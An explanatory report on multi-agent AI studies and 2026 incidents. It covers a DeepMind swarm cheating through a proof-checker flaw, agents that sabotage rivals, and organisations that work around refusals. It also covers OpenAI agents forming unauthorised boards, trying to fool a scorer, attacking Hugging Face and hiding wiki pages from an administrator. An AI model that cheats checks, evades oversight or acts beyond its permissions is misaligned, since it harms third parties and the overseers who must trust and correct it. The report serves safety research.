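Trading programs can also make markets work better. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that programs are better than people at finding mispriced assets. If the same share costs $10.00 on one exchange and $10.05 on another, a program that buys at the lower price and sells at the higher one brings the two prices together. Such trading can make it easier for others to find a buyer or seller, but it may reduce human traders' earnings.

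The benefit of a trading or pricing program depends on what it does. In the reviewed experiments, programs that placed random bids did not improve markets, and programs designed to mislead other traders made markets less efficient. Sniping programs in online auctions discourage newcomers but save users little or no money, so their overall effect is negative. Pricing software can help a shop respond to changes in demand, for instance by cutting the price of food that would otherwise go to waste. Whether customers gain overall depends partly on how competing shops' software responds to the cut.

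## Experiments with groups of AI agents

The agents in those simulated shops could do little except set prices. Other experimenters have asked groups of language-model agents to agree on letters, prove conjectures and run consultancies. Experimenters can make as many copies of a model as they like, give every group the same starting instructions, and compare how a group behaves with how one copy behaves alone.

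### How a convention forms

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Agents could see their last five rounds but were not told that they belonged to a group. Even so, groups settled on a single letter with all four models tested, taking about 15 rounds with three of them, and groups of 200 took about as long.

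The letters were equally good, and each agent saw them in a new random order every time, yet some became the convention much more often than others. When the list contained the whole alphabet, agents mostly began with A, and the group settled on it. But groups also showed a preference where individual agents had none. When Llama 3.1 agents had only Q and M to choose from, they picked M on 50.8% of 10,000 first moves, which is within the range of chance, but groups of them still settled on M more often than Q.

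The preference for M came mostly from agents that had failed with both letters. An agent that had matched its partner nearly always kept its letter, and one that had failed nearly always switched, and neither habit favours Q or M. But an agent that had failed with both letters had no obvious next move. Agents that had failed with Q and then M chose M 54.9% of the time, and those that had failed with M and then Q chose M 84.8% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M on the third move was 56.3%, and agents that had failed with both letters account for nearly four-fifths of the excess over 50%. The preference then grew, because agents playing M found more partners who matched.

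Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that the collective bias is hard to deduce from agents in isolation. This is true of a test that asks one agent for its first choice. A tester who gave a single agent the right history of failures would see the bias without a group, but it is hard to know which history to try. With two letters and five remembered rounds there are 1,024 possible histories, and with ten letters there are 10 billion.

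Critics have suggested that such results could come from *data leakage*, meaning that the models had read about naming games in their training data and were repeating the known outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds to this criticism but accepts that the question needs more work. Leakage might well explain why the groups agree at all, but it is a less natural explanation for why they agree on M.

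The experimenters also let groups settle on one letter and then added agents that always played the other. In theoretical models, such a committed minority has to make up 10–40% of a group to overturn a convention, and an experiment with people found a threshold of 25%. Among the language models, the threshold ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%. Overturning the letter that groups tended to favour anyway took more committed agents, and Llama 3.1 groups that started on the other letter abandoned it without any. The model with the 2% threshold remembered only three rounds instead of five, which probably made its old convention easier to forget, so part of the range may come from the set-up rather than the models.

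### A thousand agents and two options

In the naming game, an agent learns only what its partners do. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), each agent sees everybody's choice. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options, assigned at random. The program then picks one agent at a time, shows it the others' current choices and asks it to choose again. The agent has no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody tells it to agree with the rest.

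One formula describes the answers of nearly all the models. Let m be the share of the group that favors the first option minus the share that favors the other. The chance that an agent picks the first option is ½[1 + tanh(βm)], where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. β, called the *majority force*, measures how strongly a model follows the majority.

Suppose 30 of 50 agents favour option A, so that its lead is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent has a 55% chance of picking A. This is less than A's current share of 60%, so the majority tends to shrink. If β is 3, the chance is 77% and the majority tends to grow. The threshold between the two cases is β = 1. Slightly above it, most agents favour the same option, but the group doesn't reach full agreement. At β = 1.5, about 7% of the agents hold the minority option at any moment. Full agreement requires a β of about 2 in a group of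 50, and about 3.5 in a group of 1,000.

For most models the force weakens as the group grows, so beyond a certain size agreement becomes practically impossible. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried. The evidence at that size is thin because the preprint reports the time to agreement for only one run with 1,000 agents, using GPT-4 Turbo, and bases its claim about Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the measured force.

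*Science Advances* published the work in August 2026, according to *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026). De Marzo told Öz that the work shows "a basic ingredient" of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

It is unclear why the limit on group size exists. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to perception. Agents followed a three-to-one majority perfectly in groups of any size, but had more trouble detecting a narrow majority in a longer list. De Marzo and colleagues had considered a similar explanation, but report that the models counted about equally well whatever the length of the list. A simple test would be to show agents a percentage instead of a list. If the limit disappeared, it would offer little protection in practice, because many real systems display totals.

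A model that harmlessly follows the majority when the options are meaningless may also follow it when one option is bad. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, report that conformity can drive groups of individually well-behaved agents into stable misaligned states. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) finds that interaction can magnify or reverse agents' individual biases or create new ones, and that the effect is not proportional to group size. A trial with ten agents could therefore fail to predict how a hundred will behave.

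### Agreement on the wrong answer

Agents that are copies of one model can also act alike without influencing each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen of them gave their part of the shared code the same name. In another test, agents had to get jobs through a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each began asking for a turn many times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Asking often is sensible for one agent in a short queue. If the agents asked more often as their chances fell, this correlated failure also had a feedback loop.

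Anthropic also tested groups of four agents on "hidden profile" problems, which psychologists have long used with people. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All know the same three points in favour of Ann, and each also knows one different point in favour of Bea. The four points for Bea outweigh the three for Ann, but every agent starts by preferring Ann. The group will choose correctly only if its members share what they alone know and the others give it enough weight.

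Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models chose correctly only 17–36% of the time, worse than a coin toss. With any of the models, a single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right. Both conditions use the same model and the same facts, so the experiment isolates the effect of dividing the facts among four agents.

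More trust in colleagues would help on these problems but hurt on others. In a companion test, a listener chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a careful listener could have identified the liar by noticing contradictions, but nobody had warned it that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

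### Competition for the same thing

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is broader than any of these studies, with 15 scenarios. Five involve agents exploiting incentives at others' expense, two involve a majority or a leader swaying a group's judgement, and five involve groups that fail to adapt when instructions are unclear or conditions change. The other three involve overuse of resources, hidden messages, and instructions that drift in meaning as agents pass them on. Huang and colleagues say that these failures occurred often in repeated trials and that safeguards on individual agents cannot prevent them. The details of two scenarios suggest a more cautious reading.

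In the first experiment, three agents sold identical goods that cost them $10, and in each of ten rounds, the seller with the lowest price won. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusive if prices rose steadily or stayed at $15 or more. They ran each of three versions of the instructions five times.

| Instructions | Collusive runs |
|---|---|
| Rules and a goal of maximum profit | 1 of 5 |
| The same, with advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
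| The same, with a patient, reward-seeking personality | 3 of 5 |

They suggest that the personality made collusion more likely. But if the instructions made no difference, at least three of the four collusive runs would still fall under the same version about 23% of the time by chance. The instructions never mentioned fixing prices, but the sellers could message one another, so this was not tacit collusion in the usual sense.

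In the second scenario, agents A, B and C queue for a computer that is cheap for 20 hours and then five times as expensive. Each has a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage. An agent that finishes a stage may move one other agent to the front of the queue. A did this in four of six runs, always choosing C over B. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to take turns until they had used all 20 cheap hours and finished both their jobs, while B never finished. When each move cost $80, A and C cooperated for less time, and fewer runs ended with B's job unfinished.

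Huang and colleagues call this monopolisation, but their rules meant that not all three agents could finish. Three complete jobs need 30 hours, and no agent could afford the second stage at the higher price. If the agents had kept to the queue, their three first stages would have taken 18 hours, leaving too little time at the lower price for any of them to finish the second. The alliance treated B badly, but it completed two jobs instead of none. A fairer test would provide enough lower-priced hours for all three agents and see whether two of them still shut out the third.

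In Anthropic's "turf war" experiment, the agents also had goals that could not all succeed. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to translate, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies soon treated each other's obstruction as deliberate and began sabotaging one another's work. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or were still going after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, although the agents often locked out their rivals first.

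Unlike the queue, this conflict had an easy solution, because any of the agents could have stopped and asked a person what to do. They did so in successful runs, while in several Mythos 5 runs they instead held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. This was peaceful, but two of the three agents lost and abandoned their instructions under an agreement that no human had approved.

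### A cheat spreads through a swarm

The designers' rules created the conflicts in those experiments. Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which The Indian Express dates to 3 September 2026, instead started with a task in which the agents were supposed to help each other. The researchers had set out to study collaboration, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

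In one experiment, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro received 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The agents were told not to cheat and warned that the system would detect it. They could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library, to which the system automatically added every proof it accepted. Once the system accepted a proof of a conjecture, that conjecture was closed to the other agents.

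The run started at 11:18, and by 12:15 the swarm of AI agents had correctly proved 37 conjectures. Then one agent found a flaw in the checking program that let false proofs through. The system added the false proofs to the library along with the real ones, and other agents studied them and learned to exploit the flaw. Within 27 minutes the swarm had "solved" the remaining 34 conjectures. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) gives the share of agents in each of four camps.

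| Camp | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then used it too |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, and tried to expose or stop the cheating |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs until none were left to find |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, almost two-thirds opposed using it. The whistleblowers alerted colleagues privately and in public, stopped work in protest, filed bug reports and proposed repairs. Their opposition made no difference to the result. A single cheating agent could close a conjecture with a false proof, and the honest agents, however many there were, could not reopen it because they had no means of removing the proof from the library. Nobody was reading the bug reports during the run.

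The converts are the clearest case of a feedback loop. Some reasoned that the warning must be a bluff, since others had cheated without consequences. Others saw honest work becoming pointless as open conjectures ran out. Each act of cheating therefore gave the remaining agents more reason to cheat, much as each rioter in Granovetter's model lowers the risk for the next one. But only five of the 14 agents that cheated needed this pressure. The other nine apparently needed only to learn that the flaw existed, so more of the damage came from the library spreading the method than from it giving agents a reason to cheat.

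A large swarm is also more likely to find a flaw. If each agent working alone had a 1% chance of finding this flaw, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 did. Running the agents separately, with no library, would show how much of the cheating came from the number of agents and how much from contact between them. Leaving each conjecture open after the first proof would test whether competition led honest agents to start cheating, because they would then lose nothing when another agent cheated.

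The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke. The exact shares are less certain because the 100 agents used the same library and board, so they are not 100 separate observations. If the first public post had been a warning instead of a false proof, the sizes of the camps might have been quite different.

The researchers argue against cutting off communication, because other agents discovered and reported the cheat through the same channels that spread it. They recommend open, monitored channels and graduated penalties. The run provides more support for open channels than for penalties, since agents detected the cheat but there is no example of a penalty working.

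### Organisations compared with single agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of agents with single agents, which the DeepMind study did not do. Shen and colleagues gave 12 tasks to one agent and to an "organisation" of agents running the same model, with roles such as manager, cost specialist and web-search intern. In ten tasks, the agents wrote a proposal for a business client, in scenarios based on cases in which US agencies had penalised real companies. For example, one client is a regional bank that wants to grow, based on a lender that had grown through discriminatory loans. The other two tasks were to write software that recommends news and software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

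Organisations scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents. A language model graded the ethics of the proposals from 1 to 7, using criteria adapted from the published principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. With Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics on average, partly because they refused more often and refusals received a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. On the task of increasing painkiller sales, for example, single agents scored 5.16 and organisations 3.42. Human graders who did not know which proposals came from organisations found the same kind of gap in a sample of 74.

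Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to divided work and poor correction. An agent asked only how to save money may never consider who will be hurt, and the agent that writes the final proposal receives the savings without the objections. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. If each of five agents independently refused a request 30% of the time, and the organisation dropped the request only when all five refused, it would drop the request 0.24% of the time. Copies of one model don't decide independently, so the real figure would be higher, but working around refusals still makes each one less likely to stop the request. Adding a simple review step did not close the gap.

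Shen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that set profit against ethics. In the news task, they gave false articles more views on average than true ones, so commercial success required misinformation. The study therefore does not show how organisations of agents behave on ordinary work, where profit and ethics seldom conflict so directly. Shen and colleagues claim only that, in some realistic cases, a model follows its principles when working alone but not in an organisation, and they do not claim that this is true of every model.

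### Ideas that agents pass on

In the DeepMind swarm, agents copied something that helped them score. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would also pass on ideas unrelated to their work. They put one agent among five others that were writing software and instructed it to spread a belief. Some beliefs were benign, such as a love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over people. To find wording that spread well, they had a language model rewrite the instructions over several generations and kept the most successful versions.

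The benign beliefs generally spread better. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune to it. Agents with no task or identity of their own were more susceptible. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune.

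Papadopoulos and colleagues also passed beliefs along chains of up to ten agents, each of which met only the next. If an agent has probability p of converting another when they meet, a belief tends to spread when each carrier meets more than 1/p others. With p at 16%, each carrier would have to meet at least seven others. This is the gain formula, with gain equal to p times the number of meetings. A belief's content could change as it spread. One that began as American dominance ended as a concern for the type of computer the agents were running on. Some versions kept their content over many links, but they were hard to produce.

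They call the risk real but currently limited. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, gives another possible explanation for the reassuring result: researchers find it hard to invent the kinds of ideas that would spread in a real swarm. A later study is less reassuring. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that disabling agents' memory did not stop misaligned goals from passing to later agents, and that nobody can reliably recognise such goals from their content alone.

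The warning worked, but in the DeepMind experiment a rule against cheating failed to restrain 14 agents. Incentives may explain the difference. An agent gains nothing from adopting a stranger's enthusiasm for whales, so a reminder is enough to keep it on task. The agents that cheated gained conjectures and could see that nobody was enforcing the rule. Huang and colleagues similarly found that instructions to be fair often failed when agents could gain more by exploiting others.

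### Repetition, stakes and new models

The number of runs behind these findings varies enormously.

| Experiment | Agents per group | Runs behind each main result |
|---|---|---|
| Naming game (Flint Ashery and colleagues) | 24 | 20–40 |
| Time to agree on two options (De Marzo and colleagues) | Up to 1,000 | 5 for most sizes, 1 for the largest |
| Price setting (Huang and colleagues) | 3 | 5 |
| Queue for a computer (Huang and colleagues) | 3 | 6 |
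| Business proposals (Shen and colleagues) | Several | 15 |
| Software tasks (Shen and colleagues) | Several | 50 |
| Turf war (Anthropic) | 3 | 120 |
| Hidden profile (Anthropic) | 4 | 400 |

A result of four runs in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%, whereas the 98% rate of truces among Mythos 5 agents is uncertain by only a few percentage points. A single swarm that cheats proves that swarms can cheat, but a few runs are not enough to compare two sets of instructions or to predict how often a company's agents would fail.

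The lack of real stakes may matter less in experiments with AI agents than in experiments with people. A person playing for points knows that nothing depends on the points, but a language model receives the same kind of text whether the bank described is real or invented. The model may still notice signs of a test, and an agent that suspects a test might behave better than it would in real use. One whistleblowing agent in the DeepMind swarm guessed that the organisers had planted the problems to test for cheating, though it was wrong about their purpose if they really had set out to study collaboration.

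Most of the groups consisted of copies of one model, and Anthropic expects agents from different developers to behave less uniformly. Less uniform behavior would probably reduce failures like the flooded queue, but it might not help with a cheat that any agent can copy from a library.

The models also change quickly. The newest one in the naming game dates from July 2024, so the exact thresholds found there are weak evidence about current models. Anthropic's comparisons suggest that some failures become rarer as models improve, since Mythos 5 did far better than older models on the hidden-profile problems and in the turf war. Conformity may instead increase. In the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, the more capable models followed the majority most reliably, and in larger groups.

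## Incident reports of AI agents coordinating without permission

Researchers set up the groups in those experiments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone formed a group by themselves, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

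### Stuck agents find each other

On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. By one estimate, 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many of the agents had impossible tasks.

The agents ran separately but shared an internal software store, where they could leave notes for one another. On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, partly because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July.

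Agents began leaving messages more than once, so the coordination did not depend on one chance request for help. Other agents had set up a smaller message board about five hours before the first request, and the agent that posted the request did not know about it. Agents had also left messages in the same store in June. OpenAI wiped the store on 6 July, but new agents were leaving messages again within about 20 hours of the first new runs.

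The agents may have learned this behaviour in training. OpenAI says agents had used unauthorised boards during training since May, and one researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigation did not examine whether this training caused the behaviour in July.

### A mistake the whole group shared

Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags and received perfect scores, but they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags and fail them for cheating. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, but because the agents believed it was, they spent days trying to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face began as a search for information about the scorer.

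An agent working alone might have made the same mistake if it had read the same paper. The board made the mistake harder to correct, because experienced agents told newcomers that the scorer was strict and warned them not to look at the generated flags. An agent's run also ended when it submitted its answer, so an agent that had passed with a generated flag could not tell the others.

### Coordinators and customs

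About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a larger budget, so it could run for longer. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the newcomer became the main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer. Still, other agents gave out most of the work, and different coordinators led the attack on Hugging Face.

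The agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to keep others from interfering with shared resources. In one case, an agent prepared to take over a job from another agent that had stopped responding. It looked up how long a different agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and went ahead when nobody objected. The agent it replaced later returned and thanked it. Another agent gave the board only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then treated the silence as consent.

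Personal mailboxes caught on more slowly. An agent created the first clear example on 9 July and announced it, but nobody ever left a message there. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main board had become too crowded. Other agents eventually adopted the practice, and one mailbox grew to 124 entries.

Some customs outlasted the agents that started them. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began adding digital signatures to their messages to prove who wrote them. A later group of agents found the board and adopted the signatures too.

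The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described such groups as agent "civilisations". According to AFP's *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus replied that this account risked turning an avoidable failure of security and governance into theatre. The agents did develop customs, but these mostly solved practical problems such as crowding and duplicated work. The customs took a few days to develop, so an hour-long test would probably have missed most of them.

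### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The main organiser appointed recruiters to find volunteers, especially agents whose budgets had nearly run out. Agents that had already seen a generated flag were also good candidates, because they assumed the scorer would fail them anyway.

One such agent promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter urged it to keep its promise, writing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". In its reasoning, the agent was reluctant to waste its remaining budget but concluded that fairness required it to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues are not certain that it went ahead. In an earlier experiment, an agent agreed to try something that might crash its run and never reported back. Other agents then warned the board not to repeat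 the test.

An agent that expects to fail anyway sacrifices little by volunteering, so the mistaken belief about the scorer made volunteers easier to find. Some agents also put their own tasks first. The agent that had proposed one type of risky experiment prepared to try it, then backed out minutes before submitting its answer because the risk seemed too high.

The agents' everyday sharing is better evidence that they tended to help each other. They usually posted discoveries without any clear benefit to their own tasks, and the investigators noticed none that tried to use the others' work without contributing.

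### How the attack spread

Early on 11 July, one agent found a first way into Hugging Face's systems, and another repeated it and posted the method. The attackers exploited weaknesses in how the site processed data and used login credentials they had found exposed online. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join. The share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%, and by the afternoon about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack.

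Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. But these agents were already using an unauthorised board, and if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in total, the 1,200 on the board were only 6% of them. Most of the others may never have found the board, so nobody knows how many would have joined the attack.

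One agent noted that the attack was outside its task but continued, citing "task impossible, peers doing it". This resembles Granovetter's model of a riot, in which people join once enough others have. But the agents learned of a working method at about the same time as they saw others using it, and the method alone might have persuaded them. About 95% of the agents involved also ran on the same unreleased research model, so many may have reacted alike to the same information without influencing one another. Separating these explanations would require telling some agents about the method without letting them see that others were using it.

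The attack faded after about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once. These included all 11 that the investigators' software had identified as the most important coordinators, but also many ordinary participants, so the timing does not show that the attack depended on its coordinators. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents' control ended the runs. The attack had also produced little useful information about the scorer. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

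### Reasons and refusals

The investigators had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's motives. An agent could have more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
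| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of work | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

Most of these agents were apparently not following another agent's orders. Nearly all had a reason related to passing the test, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. These motives overlap, because information about the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully.

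Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. But the investigators report only one that refused to take part at all, after calling it malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept taking part in other ways.

The group did restrain its members at least once. An agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private data set and request access. Another agent, which had found the first way into Hugging Face, vetoed the plan because it amounted to manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied.

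A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans, and none that did so. Some wrote that reporting was not their task. Others wrote that they had no way to report, although they did not look for one. In DeepMind's swarm, 24 of 100 agents tried to expose or stop the cheating. The two groups used different models and had different instructions, so it is unclear from this comparison what makes agents report misconduct.

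### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI set the dates and agreed with the investigators on seven questions for them to answer. Six of these closely matched questions the investigators had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

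OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts for the investigators, which contained about 30% of the activity related to the attack. After the investigators pointed out that the selection was incomplete, the company supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and identified the likely author of 99 among the agents in those transcripts. They estimate that the final set covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the week they studied.

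The three investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This was awkward because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. The investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. Agents in the incident had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as tests. The message counts are fairly reliable because they come mainly from the board itself, but the findings on motives and refusals depend much more on the analysis agents' interpretation.

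Critics argued that the inquiry was not independent, because the company under investigation limited its scope, could delete passages and could decline to invite the investigators back. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues had already acknowledged in their report that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

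That candid admission supports part of the criticism. The published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, so the greater risk is probably that they omit something important.

The incident also provides limited evidence about ordinary use because, for the test, OpenAI had asked the agents to hack programs and had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The investigators think the filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, though they did not test this.

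The most important gap is the lack of a comparison with agents that could not communicate. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. They also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

An invented example shows why communication between agents could matter. Suppose an attack requires three discoveries, and each agent has an independent 2% chance of making each one. A single agent has a 0.0008% chance of making all three, so there is only about a 1% chance that any of 1,200 isolated agents would succeed. If the agents share their discoveries, the group is almost certain to have all three. The advantage of sharing would be smaller if an agent that made one discovery was more likely to make the others.

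Researchers could measure the difference a message board makes by running the same tasks with and without one. Nobody can currently do this with the main model, because OpenAI deactivated it after the incident and says even its own researchers cannot use it.

### The German wiki

As in the Hugging Face attack, agents created their own message board on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone can edit. Researchers found it in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted 18,000 messages there over six weeks under 3,700 names.

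Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* dates the first activity to 11 May. Some of the agents were apparently answering questions that required searching the web within a time limit, and they used the wiki to share answers. This would make the test misleading, because an agent that copied an answer would appear to have found it by searching.

The site's administrator thought the pages were spam and began deleting about 100 a day, while the agents created about 400. When agents noticed that he was deleting pages alphabetically, they gave some new ones names beginning with "ZZZ" so he would reach them last. They also replaced the front page with their own links nine times, and he restored it each time. The feedback loop here included a person, whose deletions prompted the agents to find new ways to keep their pages online.

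The evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI is strong but not conclusive. About half of the accounts had names that referred to the company, but anyone can choose such a name. Server information linked much of the activity to Microsoft's cloud service, which many organisations use. ANI's *Rogue OpenAI Agents Turn German Website Into Message Board For Other Bots* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It relays a Reuters report, based partly on information from two people familiar with the incident, that OpenAI had known about it for weeks.

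OpenAI said it could not respond to the findings without seeing them and that the researchers had refused it access before publication. It also said the German activity was unconnected to the Hugging Face attack. The number of agents is uncertain, since one agent could have used several names.

Within days, Fortune (2026) reported activity on 12 more websites and said researchers believed these agents were a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face. These agents had permission to use the web, so they did not have to escape a closed test environment first. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, found other sites by giving his own AI agent the published data and telling it to look for similar traces. This method finds groups that resemble known ones and could easily miss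 agents that write differently.

### Test runs at the UK AI Security Institute

A third case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do.

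AISI had run the test 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to an AISI statement quoted by Cyber Daily. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). Information Security Buzz reports that AISI contained the incident within about an hour and committed to an independent review with METR. It also reports that AISI worked with GitHub, a public site for storing code, to remove material the agents had left there.

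Public code repositories can connect test runs that are supposed to be separate, because files stay there after the agent that posted them has stopped. This affects how to interpret the ten runs out of 122. The behaviour arose independently in about 8% of runs if each agent acted without help from earlier ones, but only once if one agent left instructions online and the other nine followed them.

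## Whether safe agents make a safe group

OpenAI and AISI both meant to test agents one at a time. Even if the agents had stayed apart, many safety researchers would distrust the results, because an agent's behavior depends partly on what other agents do, and a test of one agent leaves the others out. A group can therefore still do harm even if every member has passed.

This argument shows only that such failures can happen, not that they are common. Darius and colleagues add that a group can also do well when some of its members behave badly. In the colouring game, a bot that sometimes chose at random would have looked faulty by itself, but three such bots helped their group.

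### What a test of one agent leaves out

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. An early draft gives a hypothetical example in which two countries' AI systems, A and B, detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system can act at once, wait for human approval or switch itself off. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's mirror them.

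| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| A waits | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| A switches off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A does better by waiting for approval when B is off, as in a test of A alone. It also waits if it expects B to wait. But if it expects B to act, it gets 2 by waiting and 3 by acting, so it acts without approval. The same is true of B, so two systems that passed their tests may both act and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each if both had waited.

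Language models can also behave differently depending on whether they are dealing with a person or another AI. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama 2, on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways of manipulating AI systems, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. The model tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases when the scorer was presented as another AI, but never when it was presented as a person. The 4% rate is a poor guide to ordinary models, because the documents had taught this one how to manipulate AI systems, but a test with only human scorers would have missed the behaviour.

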